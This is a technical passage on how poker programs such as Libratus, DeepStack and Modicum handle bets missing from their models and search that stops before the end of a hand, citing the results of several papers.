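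Researchers also use "gift" for value that a program can risk to exploit an opponent. Farina (2021), in *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, describes measuring the opponent's mistakes during play and using their value to limit how much the program risks. If those mistakes have been worth $3 to the program on average, it can depart from equilibrium in a way that risks up to $3 and still expect at least the game's value overall. The program takes this risk to try to win more from the opponent's predicted weaknesses, whereas Reach solving uses gifts to defend better against the opponent's other hands.

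That form of safety is hard to apply to full no-limit hold'em, where programs only approximate an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore protect the worst-case result of the program's own strategy instead of the game's value. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise argues that the traditional standard is too strict, because even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

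Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, combine both aims in a single gadget game. Their solver gives a weight α to the average margin over the hands the opponent is believed to hold, and a weight 1 − α to the smallest margin. If the estimated payoffs are wrong by at most Δ, exploitability exceeds that of the best strategy available in the subgames by at most

2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α),

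provided the denominator is positive. Here τ is the largest relative difference between the believed probability of a hand and its probability in equilibrium. With α = 0, the limit is 2Δ, as for Maxmargin with estimated payoffs. With α = 0.2 and τ = 1, it rises to 5Δ. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents who seem to play very differently from equilibrium, who are also the ones a program would most want to exploit.

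## How Libratus answered bets missing from its model

The safe methods described so far take their fixed payoffs from the blueprint. The blueprint has no strategy for the rest of the hand after an off-tree bet, so it provides no value for that situation. A player with 20,000 chips can choose among almost 20,000 actions, and an abstraction contains only a few of them. Brown and Sandholm consider spacing the bets every $10 instead of every $100, which would reduce rounding errors but make the abstraction prohibitively large and slow to solve. Some bet sizes will always be missing, and the opponent can choose one of them.

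### Action translation

Before Libratus and DeepStack, the leading programs used action translation, which treats an off-tree bet as if it were one of the bets in the abstraction.

The simplest way to handle a bet missing from the model is to treat it as the most similar bet in the model. A common measure of similarity divides the smaller bet by the larger one. Suppose the model contains a bet of 100 chips and an all-in bet (everything the player has left) of 10,000. A bet of √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 chips is equally similar to both, so the program responds to a bet of 900 exactly as it would to a bet of 100.

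Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) showed in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* that an opponent can profit from such a rule without knowing anything else about the program's strategy. If the program treats bets of half the pot and one and a half times the pot as the same bet, the opponent can make the large bet with strong hands and the small one with weak hands. Schnizlein and colleagues also developed a method that estimated the cutoffs accurately within 100 hands.

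To show how serious the problem was, they wrote a player that ignored its own cards. Its victim's abstraction allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. The card-blind player called until the first three public cards appeared and folded if the victim then bet. Otherwise, it made the largest bet that the victim would treat as pot-sized. After the next card, it made the smallest bet that the victim would treat as all-in. By then the pot was much bigger than the victim's strategy assumed, so the victim folded too often. The card-blind player won $27 a hand with a big blind of $2. That is about 13,500 mbb/h, or 18 times what it would have won from an opponent that folded every hand.

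Schnizlein and colleagues reduced these losses by translating a missing bet at random to one of the two nearest bets in the model, with the closer one more likely. The card-blind player then lost $5.66 a hand. Another opponent, which bet larger with its best quarter of hands and smaller with the rest, still won $1.50 a hand, down from $5.42. In Leduc Hold'em, random translation lowered exploitability in all 16 comparisons, by 9% to 59%.

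### The pseudo-harmonic mapping

The best-known formula for these probabilities comes from Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*. They found the earlier formulas highly exploitable and proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let *A* and *B* be the nearest smaller and larger bets in the abstraction, as multiples of the pot. The program treats a bet of *x* times the pot as *A* with probability

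*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)),

and otherwise as *B*.

In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, so *x* = 0.2. The nearest options in the abstraction are a check (*A* = 0) and a quarter-pot bet (*B* = 0.25). The formula gives (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the rest of the time.

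The formula gives the right calling rate in a simplified game with a single bet. A bluff of *x* times the pot risks *x* to win 1, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + *x*). That probability is 80% for a quarter-pot bet and 83.3% for the bet in the example. If we count a check as a bet of zero that the program always calls, the mapping gives an average calling rate of (1/6 × 100%) + (5/6 × 80%) = 83.3%, which equals the break-even rate for the example bet.

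A real hand usually continues after the call, and the program then has the wrong idea of how much money is in the pot. Claudico, which Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm built for a match against four professionals in 2015, used the pseudo-harmonic mapping and made two conspicuous mistakes for this reason:

- Claudico folded an ace and a four before any public cards appeared, after putting in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed only about a 25% chance of winning to make calling worthwhile, and it had about 33% against the opponent's actual pair of nines. It had translated the opponent's raise into a smaller one, so it was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000.
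- Claudico folded a king and a ten in the third round after putting in about three quarters of its chips, although it held a pair and had a chance of making a flush. In the previous round the opponent had raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did.

Doug Polk, one of the professionals, agreed with Ganzfried that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed. Ganzfried got the impression that Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness. Such mistakes are rare, but an opponent who knows about them can try to provoke them.

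A different mapping or better bet sizes would not have removed the problem, because there would still be gaps between the modeled sizes. Some programs tried to correct the discrepancy with their next bet, but this meant betting an amount they would not otherwise have chosen. Claudico solved the last betting round during play, starting from the true pot size, but had no such correction in the first three rounds.

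Even immediately after the bet, translation makes the program respond as if calling required a different chance of winning than it does. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses the example of a bet of 12,000 chips when the nearest bets in the abstraction are 10,000 and 15,000. If the pot held 10,000 chips before the bet, a player who expects no further betting needs a 35% chance of winning to call. The program's two available responses are designed for bets that require 33% and 37.5%. The same work describes random translation as a grossly inadequate fix.

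### Nested subgame solving

Libratus's alternative was to compute a response to the exact bet during the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, which Brown later wrote with colleagues, calls this the key breakthrough behind Libratus's superhuman play. The method works as follows:

1. The opponent makes an off-tree bet, such as $150 when the abstraction contains only $100 and $200.
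2. The program builds a subgame that starts immediately after the $150 bet. It may limit the bet sizes available later in the subgame.
3. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program sets the fixed payoff to the value of the best action in the abstraction that the opponent could have taken instead of betting $150.
4. The program solves the resulting gadget game.
5. It adds the $150 bet and the new strategy to the blueprint.
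6. If the opponent makes another off-tree bet, the program repeats the process, using the enlarged blueprint.

Suppose that with one hand the opponent could have earned an average of $40 by checking, $60 by betting $100, or $50 by betting $200. The fixed payoff for that hand is $60, the highest of the three. With a weaker hand, the best option might be a check worth $10, which becomes that hand's fixed payoff. If the new strategy keeps the opponent from earning more than these amounts with either hand, the opponent gains nothing by choosing a bet outside the abstraction.

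Betting $150 may be a mistake with some hands. If the opponent can earn at most $45 with the first hand after that bet, they have given up $15 compared with betting $100. Reach solving counts this $15 as a gift and could add it to the fixed payoff anyway. Brown and Sandholm therefore use the value of the best alternative from the start instead of estimating the value of the off-tree bet.

A strictly safe version would need a blueprint strategy for play after the $150 bet. The program could create one by translation and then calculate the most the opponent could earn against it. Brown and Sandholm rejected this approach because it would be slow and would probably perform badly, since translated strategies are highly exploitable. They used estimates instead, as they did for other subgames.

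The quality of the result depends on whether the abstraction contains a good alternative for each hand. If $150 is the best bet with some hand and would earn $62 against optimal play, the estimate of $60 is only $2 too low, even though the abstraction lacks that bet. Brown and Sandholm found that an abstraction generally needs only a few near-optimal actions for the estimates to be close, which is much easier than including every bet an opponent might make. The "provable safety guarantee" in their Libratus paper is the limit based on errors in the estimates, not strict safety.

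Brown and Sandholm call the procedure above the "inexpensive" version because the program solves only what follows the off-tree bet. This version cannot use unsafe solving, which requires the probability that the opponent would make this bet with each hand. The blueprint lacks these probabilities for bets it does not contain.

The more computationally demanding version starts one step earlier, at the opponent's decision. It adds the $150 bet to the available actions and solves everything that could follow from any of them. The solver then calculates which hands would bet $150, which makes unsafe solving possible. If the opponent's first action of the hand is off-tree, the program has to solve the entire game again.

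### The experiment with a missing bet

Brown and Sandholm compared these methods with translation in a form of flop hold'em where players could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot. The game allowed only one bet before the flop and three after it. Neither player's model grouped any hands, so card abstraction could not affect the results.

One player used a model without the 0.75-pot bet, while the opponent could make that bet at any time. When the opponent made it, the first player either translated it to a bet in the model or solved the subgame that followed. That subgame also left out the 0.75-pot bet, so the player had to solve another one if the opponent made the bet again. The researchers then calculated how much a worst-case opponent could win. All the solving methods used estimates wherever they needed payoffs.

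| Response to the missing bet | Start of the subgame | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | None | 1,465 |
| Resolving | After the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving | Before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | After the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | After the bet | 119.1 |

Translation was about twelve times as exploitable as the best solving method, and almost twice as exploitable as folding every hand. The missing bet lay halfway between two that the model contained, so the gap was not especially wide. The pseudo-harmonic formula treats a 0.75-pot bet as a half-pot bet with probability 3/7 and as a full-pot bet with probability 4/7. Either way, the player continues with the wrong pot size, and the opponent can repeat the bet later in the hand. This probably explains much of the loss, although Brown and Sandholm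 do not break the loss down by cause.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that safe solving is better than unsafe solving. The main comparison is 119 mbb/h for Reach-Maxmargin and 148 for unsafe solving, but the two methods started at different points. When both started before the bet, the difference was less than 1 mbb/h. Resolving, which is also designed to be safe, did slightly worse than unsafe solving despite starting after the bet. Almost all the improvement therefore came from computing a response to the actual bet rather than from the choice of solving method.

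Maxmargin also beat resolving here, although resolving usually does better when payoffs are estimated. Brown and Sandholm thought the estimates in this experiment were probably quite accurate, which may explain the difference. The test was simple, with two betting rounds and only one bet size missing from the model, whereas in full no-limit hold'em almost every size is missing.

### Libratus during a hand

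In the first two betting rounds, Libratus normally followed its blueprint. If the opponent made a bet missing from the model, Libratus rounded it to a nearby size in the model. Its designers limited the rounding error by including many bet sizes in these rounds. They included more sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because only the opponent's bets need rounding. For the first few actions of the hand, an optimization algorithm chose the sizes by adjusting them until small changes brought no further improvement.

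Brown and Sandholm chose not to solve subgames this early because the blueprint already distinguished every hand in the first two rounds. So much of the game remained that solving a subgame during play would have required heavy abstraction, and the solution would probably have been no better than the blueprint. Libratus did solve the subgame when no further bets or raises were possible, because the remaining game was then small enough to solve in detail.

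When the fourth public card appeared, Libratus built a new model of the rest of the hand, with no card grouping and many bet sizes, and solved it with the unsafe method. Each time the opponent bet after that, it solved a new subgame with the safe method, so it no longer had to translate bets. The solver was an optimized form of CFR+, a variant of CFR that works well for solving small games precisely. Brown and Sandholm report that it ran on 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game.

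Libratus also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, which a blueprint computed months earlier could not have done so freely. At the first point of subgame solving, it picked a random percentage between 0 and 8 and either increased or decreased all its bet sizes by that percentage for the rest of the hand. A bet that would normally have been 1,000 chips could be anywhere from 920 to 1,080. Opponents had to keep adapting because they could not prepare responses to a fixed set of sizes.

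The designers still made the general choice of bet sizes. *RL-CFR* (2024) describes a program that learns which bets to include in each situation. Over 100,000 hands, it won by 21 mbb/h against a method that chose the best of three fixed sets of bets, and it ran in a third of the time.

### The overnight self-improver

Rounding bets in the early rounds still made Libratus's responses slightly wrong and distorted the estimated values that the solver used later in the hand. To reduce these errors during the 20-day match, a third component, the self-improver, added new bets to the blueprint overnight.

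Each day, the self-improver started with the bet sizes that the four professionals had used most in the first betting round. It chose three to add to the abstraction, favoring sizes that were used often and were far from the nearest one already included. The available computers could typically handle three additions in 24 hours.

The self-improver then computed a strategy for play after each new bet, using a method similar to subgame solving. If the calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the result to its blueprint and used it whenever an opponent made that bet or one close to it. Over the match, this took about 3 million core-hours, about as much as solving subgames during play and half as much as computing the original blueprint.

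Brown and Sandholm distinguish this from opponent exploitation, in which a program changes its strategy to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, such as folding too often. The self-improver used the professionals' bets only to decide which gaps to fill. It then computed approximate equilibrium responses without assuming that the professionals would keep making any particular mistakes, so the responses are useful against anyone who makes the same bets.

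When the self-improver computed a strategy for a new bet size, it usually included a default bet as well, so the opponent could choose between them. Another version left the default out, which amounts to assuming that the opponent always uses the new size. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this is riskier and could even count as exploitation. Libratus used these strategies only against opponents who chose the new size most of the time.

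The self-improver could fill only a small share of the gaps. At three bet sizes a night, it could add fewer than 60 during the match. It also handled only first-round bets, so Libratus would still round off-tree bets in the second round. It could fill a gap only after the professionals had found and used it. Brown and Sandholm's published tests against another program compare Libratus with and without nested solving but do not measure the self-improver's effect.

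### Continual re-solving in DeepStack

DeepStack avoided rounding bets in the early rounds too, because it computed a new strategy for every decision from the start of the hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues call this continual re-solving in *DeepStack* (2017). They developed it at about the same time as nested subgame solving, and both teams say they worked independently.

DeepStack did not store a strategy for the whole game. It kept a probability for each hand it might itself hold, given its earlier play, and a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each hand. It updated this information as follows:

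- After its own action, DeepStack used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of its own hands. It replaced the opponent's values with those from the solution for the action it had chosen.
- After a new public card, it removed hands that were no longer possible and took the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
- After the opponent's action, it changed nothing.

The last rule let DeepStack avoid translation. The stored values already limited what the opponent could earn by choosing any action, so they remained suitable limits after the opponent chose one. After a $150 bet, DeepStack solved the game again from the actual pot. Libratus's fixed payoffs worked in much the same way, since they also came from what the opponent could have earned by acting differently.

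In theory, continual re-solving can come as close to an equilibrium as desired. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its exploitability is less than *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*, where ε is the largest error in the values DeepStack uses where its search stops, *T* is the number of CFR iterations, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof assumes that the solver considers every legal action. In practice, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, so the guarantee did not apply. Libratus and DeepStack could both start from the opponent's exact bet, but they still used a limited set of bets to calculate what might happen next.

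DeepStack could respond to an unexpected bet in any round, and it solved each situation in under five seconds on a single graphics card. In the early rounds, it had to stop its search before the end of the hand and rely on a neural network's estimates. Libratus's subgames always ran to the end of the hand, so they needed no such estimates, but Libratus could not use them until the third round. Unlike DeepStack, Libratus also changed its bet sizes between hands.

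## Search that stops before the end of the hand

Libratus's subgames always ran to the end of the hand, so for the first two betting rounds it relied on a blueprint that took up terabytes of memory. Chess programs don't need to store so much because they search only a limited number of moves ahead. A poker program can also limit its search this way, but it needs a different kind of estimate for the value of the positions where the search stops.

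### Why one value per position is not enough

When a chess program stops searching at a position, it gives that position a single number, which estimates the result if both players play perfectly from there. If these numbers are exact, the program can work backwards from them to a perfect move.

With hidden information, even exact numbers can be useless. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos (2018) show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice hidden. Player 1's payoffs are:

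| Player 1's choice | Player 2 plays rock | Player 2 plays paper | Player 2 plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this strategy, rock loses 1 point 40% of the time and wins 2 points 20% of the time, for an average of zero. Paper and scissors also average zero.

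The three positions that can follow player 1's choice are therefore each worth 0 in equilibrium. A search that stops there compares three zeros, so every strategy gets the same value. It might choose scissors every time, and an opponent who noticed would play rock and win 2 points a game.

The zeros are correct only while player 2 keeps to the 40-40-20 mixture. Player 2 cannot see player 1's move, so the best reply depends on how often player 1 makes each choice. Treating the zeros as fixed is similar to the mistake in unsafe subgame solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, except that the assumption here is about the opponent's future play.

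### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

The remedy is to give the opponent one more decision where the search stops. The opponent chooses among several continuation strategies, each a fixed way of playing the rest of the game. Every position then has one value for each continuation strategy.

In the example, player 2's continuation strategies are rock, paper and scissors, and the values of each position are the entries in its row of the table. Player 2 must make the same choice in all positions they cannot tell apart. Without this restriction, player 2 would answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, and player 1 would seem to lose every game.

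Suppose player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Player 1's average result is

- *p* − 2*s* if player 2 continues with rock,
- 2*s* − *r* if player 2 continues with paper,
- 2*r* − 2*p* if player 2 continues with scissors.

Player 2 picks the continuation with the lowest result. The three results, weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, always add up to zero, so the lowest can never be above zero. It equals zero only if all three do, which requires *r* = *p* = 2*s*, or probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The search still stops after one move, but it now finds the equilibrium.

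Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove a general version of this result for two-player zero-sum games. The program must have followed some exact equilibrium strategy up to the point where the search begins. To play the searched part of the game perfectly, it is then enough to know two sets of numbers:

- For each position where the search stops, the program needs the result of continuing with that equilibrium strategy against every pure undominated strategy the opponent could use. A pure strategy is one that never randomizes.
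- For each information set from which the opponent can enter the searched part, the program needs the most the opponent could earn against the equilibrium strategy. These numbers act as limits, like the fixed payoffs in resolving. A search from the start of the game does not need them.

To see why this works, suppose the program must follow the equilibrium strategy once the search stops, while the opponent may do anything. If the program also follows that strategy in the part of the game being searched, it guarantees itself the value of the game. No other strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent can respond to it. The strategy found by the search is therefore as good as the equilibrium strategy. The search requires only the values of the equilibrium strategy, not the strategy itself.

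Nobody has those values for full no-limit hold'em. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues argue in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) that one typically cannot find the later part of an equilibrium without also finding the earlier part. They conclude that the theorem can guide the design of a program but cannot guarantee how well a particular program will play.

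They also adapt the theorem to a program that continues with any fixed strategy, such as its blueprint. If the opponent can choose any pure undominated continuation, the search finds a strategy that the program can complete without becoming more exploitable than the blueprint. Resolving provides the same kind of safety, but this guarantee requires a set of continuation strategies far too large to use.

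### Choosing a few continuation strategies

Brown, Sandholm and Amos found that ten or fewer continuation strategies were enough for strong play. The opponent chooses one separately at each information set where the search stops, so ten strategies and 100 such information sets give 10^100 combinations.

They built the list in two ways for Modicum, their poker program. For searches that stopped at the end of the second betting round, they used the opponent's blueprint strategy and three biased versions of it. One multiplied the probability of folding by ten and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%. An opponent who normally folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30% would then fold about 53% of the time. Another favored checking and calling, and the third favored betting and raising. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, an opponent could switch to any of these versions against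 it without doing any worse, so a program should be prepared for all of them.

For the first round, they let the program generate the list:

1. The list starts with only the opponent's blueprint strategy.
2. The program solves the early part of the game, with the opponent limited to the strategies on the list once the search stops.
3. It computes an approximate best response to its own solution, assuming that it will follow the blueprint after the search stops.
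4. It adds this best response to the list and returns to step 2, until there are ten strategies.

Step 3 is relatively cheap because the program's own strategy is fixed, so there is only one player left to optimize.

Because the real blueprint is not an exact equilibrium, some of these strategies beat it. A program that prepares for them while its own play follows the blueprint may become too cautious. Modicum corrected for this by penalizing the opponent's alternatives. In Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm later let every player, including the program, choose among four continuation strategies instead.

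### When the opponent plays outside the set

A real opponent may use a strategy that is not on the list. If that strategy is a mixture of those on the list, the program is still protected, because its result is an average of results it has already prepared for. Against any other strategy, its protection depends on which strategies the list contains.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the list contains only rock and paper. The search then maximizes the smaller of *p* − 2*s* and 2*s* − *r*. It chooses to play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, which appears to win 0.4 points a game. An opponent who always plays scissors wins 1.6 points a game from this strategy, whereas always playing rock would lose at most 1 point a game against any opponent.

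Now suppose the list contains three biased versions of the equilibrium strategy, each multiplying the probability of one choice by ten and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. The version biased towards rock plays it 87% of the time. Each version is equivalent to sometimes playing the equilibrium strategy and otherwise always making the same single choice. Every strategy for player 1 averages zero against the equilibrium strategy, so only the single choices affect how player 1's strategies compare, and the search again finds 40-40-20. Player 1 is then safe even against an opponent who always plays rock, which no mixture of the three versions does.

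The list therefore does not have to contain the opponent's actual strategy, but it does have to contain strategies that punish the mistakes the program might make. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point about continuation strategies in general. Multiplying a probability of zero by ten leaves it at zero, so no biased version of the blueprint includes an action that the blueprint never takes, or a bet size missing from the abstraction. If only such an action would punish a mistake, the search does not penalize that mistake.

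Brown, Sandholm and Amos measured the effect of a longer list in flop hold'em, a version of the game that ends after the second betting round. The opponent opened with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, but the program's model contained only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. The program searched to the end of the first round and used safe subgame solving after that. At each stopping point, it averaged the values of the corresponding positions after the two modeled bets.

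With only one value per position, the program was more exploitable than if it had used the pseudo-harmonic mapping to translate the bet. With more values it did significantly better than translation, and with 16 it was almost as hard to exploit as if the bet had been in the model from the start. The subgames were about 10,000 times smaller than if the search had continued to the end of the game. The experiment covers a single unexpected bet at the start of a two-round game, so it is a much easier test than full no-limit hold'em.

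### Modicum

Modicum played full heads-up no-limit hold'em on a 4-core processor with 16 GB of memory, averaging 20 seconds per hand. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute and 5 GB to store. In the first two betting rounds, it searched to the end of the current round, and from the third round on, it solved to the end of the hand.

Its two opponents had won the Annual Computer Poker Competition, Baby Tartanian8 in 2016 and Slumbot in 2018. Both played fixed strategies without search. Baby Tartanian8's strategy had taken about 2 million core-hours and 18 TB of memory to compute, and Slumbot's about 250,000 core-hours and 2 TB.

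Brown, Sandholm and Amos also tested two reduced versions of Modicum, one that played directly from the blueprint and one that searched but used only the blueprint's value for each position. The table shows each version's win rate in mbb/h, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
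| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Only the full version beat either opponent. Against Baby Tartanian8, search with a single value improved the result by 47 mbb/h, and the additional values added another 16. Against Slumbot, the additional values improved the result by 12 mbb/h, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out chance. Search with single values can thus help against fixed opponents, even though it does not protect against one who adapts.

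Modicum's wins were small compared with Libratus's win over Baby Tartanian8, which was by 63 ± 28 mbb/h. Brown, Sandholm and Amos thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, but they had built it with less than 0.1% of Libratus's computing resources. They had also avoided bet sizes that the two opponents probably lacked in their models, so Modicum did not win by deliberately exploiting how those opponents rounded bets.

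Local best response is a test opponent that looks for weaknesses in a program and has access to its complete strategy. It calculates how likely the program is to hold each hand, then chooses an action using a simple assumption about the rest of the play. Its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. One version could use ten bet sizes in the second round that were missing from Modicum's blueprint. It lost to Modicum by 1,377 ± 115 mbb/h, whereas similar test opponents had beaten earlier programs that did not use search by hundreds or thousands of mbb/h.

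This shows that Modicum did not share those programs' weakness to unexpected bets, but not that its exploitability was low. The test opponent lost almost twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. It had to open with a bet of 0.75 times the pot and could not fold in the first round, so it played many bad hands. A second version, which could fold in the first round but had no choice of bet sizes, lost by 570 ± 42.

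Modicum also did not meet the theorem's conditions. It used an approximate blueprint and a short list of continuations, and it relied on unsafe solving in the first two rounds and when it first reached the third, according to an appendix to the preprint of *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

At the end of the second round, Modicum estimated values by simulating the rest of the hand with each continuation strategy. This would take longer in games with more moves, so Brown, Sandholm and Amos also trained a neural network to predict the four values. That version took 31 seconds per hand and finished 2 ± 9 mbb/h ahead of Baby Tartanian8, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

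### Values that depend on both players' possible hands

DeepStack instead used one continuation for each player but recalculated the values whenever the strategies in the search changed. Its neural network took as input the public cards, the size of the pot and both players' ranges, where a range is the probability of each hand a player might hold. The network estimated the value of every hand for each player if both played well from there.

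In the rock-paper-scissors example, the probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* are the equivalent of player 1's range. If player 1 chooses each option a third of the time, player 2's best reply is rock, so the correct values for player 1's rock, paper and scissors are 0, +1 and −2. CFR then plays paper more often. Once paper is common enough, player 2's best reply becomes scissors, the values change to +2, −2 and 0, and CFR moves back towards rock. These changing values keep correcting the strategy, whereas fixed values of zero would give CFR no information about which option to play more often.

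Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's network for the third round on 10 million random situations, which took more than 175 core-years to solve. They trained the second-round network on another million situations, which took half a year of computation on one graphics card. They solved these with a search that used the third-round network, so its errors could carry over into the second-round network.

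Modicum's method was much cheaper, mainly because it only needed to evaluate best responses to a fixed blueprint. Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate that computing an equilibrium in a large game costs about 1,000 times as much as computing a best response. They compare the two approaches as follows:

| | Several values per position | Values based on both ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Modicum | DeepStack |
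| Computation before play | Under 1,000 core-hours | Over 1 million core-hours |
| Numbers entering the network | 34 | Over 2,000 |
| Numbers leaving the network | 4 | Over 1,000 |
| Evaluations of each stopping point | Once per search | About 500 per search with the best methods for poker |
| Blueprint needed | Yes | No |

DeepStack's approach also has advantages. Its network learns how to respond to many different strategies, not just one blueprint, which helps when no good blueprint exists. The network usually doesn't need the exact sequence of bets, because two sequences that produce the same pot and ranges call for the same play. In Modicum's approach, a more precise search needs more continuation strategies, and the computation required for solving grows in proportion to their number.

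The match results do not show which approach plays better. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 486 ± 40 mbb/h over 44,852 hands, after a statistical correction for luck, but the professionals were not specialists in heads-up play. Modicum beat an earlier top program, and Brown, Sandholm and Amos note that nobody had shown DeepStack doing so. Local best response found no weakness in either DeepStack or Modicum. It lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/h in every setting Moravčík and colleagues tried, so it gave no positive lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability.

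DeepStack's theorem bounds exploitability in terms of ε, the largest error in the values that the network returns. The published figures are instead average losses, a standard measure of error, on situations that the network had not seen in training. They were 0.026 of the pot for the third round and 0.034 for the second. An average over random situations does not rule out a much larger error in a particular one, and an opponent could steer towards that situation. The training values were also approximate, because Moravčík and colleagues computed them with only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in.

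### ReBeL and Student of Games

Later programs also used values based on both players' ranges. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which learns its values by playing against itself. It treats the public information and the players' ranges as a single position, called a public belief state. The paper proves that ReBeL approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The network's input grows with the number of information sets possible in a public situation, so the method suits games like poker, where each player has a limited number of possible hands.

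*Student of Games* (2021) describes a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, and games with hidden information. The algorithm beat the strongest openly available program for heads-up no-limit hold'em and the best existing program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives search for a hidden fugitive. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to perfect play as computing power and the neural network's capacity to represent the values increase. The proof alone does not establish how exploitable the trained poker program was, because that program had finite computing power and network capacity.

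### When learned values are reliable

A value function (the rule or network that supplies the values) can fail in positions that the current strategies never reach, even if it gives the results of equilibrium play after the search stops. Kovařík and colleagues initially believed that giving these results was enough, then found a counterexample.

In one example, two players play matching pennies for 1 point, except that two heads is worth slightly more. Player 1 then chooses either to do nothing or to "go mad" and give 1,000 points to player 2. Going mad is a mistake, but an equilibrium for the rest of the game can include it in positions that player 1's current strategy never reaches, because those positions don't affect the average result. A value function may therefore assign all of those positions disastrous values for player 1.

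CFR fails with such a value function:

1. At first, both players choose heads and tails equally often. Every position is reachable, so all the values are correct.
2. Two heads pay slightly more, so player 1 switches to always choosing heads. Player 2 responds by always choosing tails.
3. Player 1 now loses 1 point a game and should switch to tails. But player 1 never plays tails at the moment, so the value function assumes that player 1 would go mad afterwards. It values the switch at −999 instead of +1.
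4. Player 1 keeps choosing heads, and the average strategy approaches heads every time. This loses about 1 point a game, whereas the equilibrium roughly breaks even.

For CFR to work, the values must also be correct in positions that a player could reach by changing only their own strategy. Kovařík and colleagues call this counterfactual optimality and prove that it is enough for CFR to converge to an equilibrium. A program can get such values by solving the rest of the game and then replacing each player's actions in these unreached positions with a best response. Running CFR on the rest of the game also works, as long as the program tracks the two players' probabilities separately. If it combines them into a single probability for each position, it can no longer tell what would happen if only one player changed strategy.

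Kovařík and colleagues write that ReBeL's theorems use the weaker kind of value function, but that the program itself probably avoided the problem because it solved subgames with CFR. DeepStack's training also used a version of CFR.

A stricter condition, which CFR does not need, requires correct values even in positions reached only if both players change strategy. Kovařík and colleagues obtain these values by adding a little random play to the earlier part of the game and shrinking the amount to zero, much as equilibrium refinements use trembles.

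The correct values may also not be unique. In the rock-paper-scissors example, all of player 2's replies tie when player 1 plays 40-40-20. If player 2 chooses rock, player 1's rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, +1 and −2, but if player 2 chooses paper, they are worth −1, 0 and +2. A network trained on a mixture of solutions will tend to average them. Kovařík and colleagues do not settle whether such averages are always valid, but the averaging caused no problems in their experiments.

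Those experiments used Leduc Hold'em and two bidding games, Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, all small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The researchers trained networks on random ranges and used them in a search that stopped partway through each game. With well-trained networks, exploitability fell below 0.01 on a normalized scale, about the same as when CFR+ solved the whole game. As a check, they replaced the network with a function that always returned the same values, and exploitability rose to 0.2 in Leduc Hold'em, 0.5 in Goofspiel and 0.7 in Oshi-Zumo. In all three games, networks with larger errors produced more exploitable strategies.

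The researchers also tested public situations left out of the training data. The largest errors were around 0.1 in Leduc Hold'em and Oshi-Zumo but 2.6 in Goofspiel. Goofspiel had only nine public situations where the search stopped, so leaving one out removed much of the data. Larger games have many more situations to learn from, but researchers cannot check the resulting strategies exactly.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that changing the probability of one hidden position can change the correct value of any other position with the same public information. In general, a value function therefore needs the ranges for the whole public situation. In hold'em, each player's range covers at most 1,326 hands, but Stratego and Fog of War chess have far too many hidden positions to list.

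## Choosing among the equilibria of a subgame

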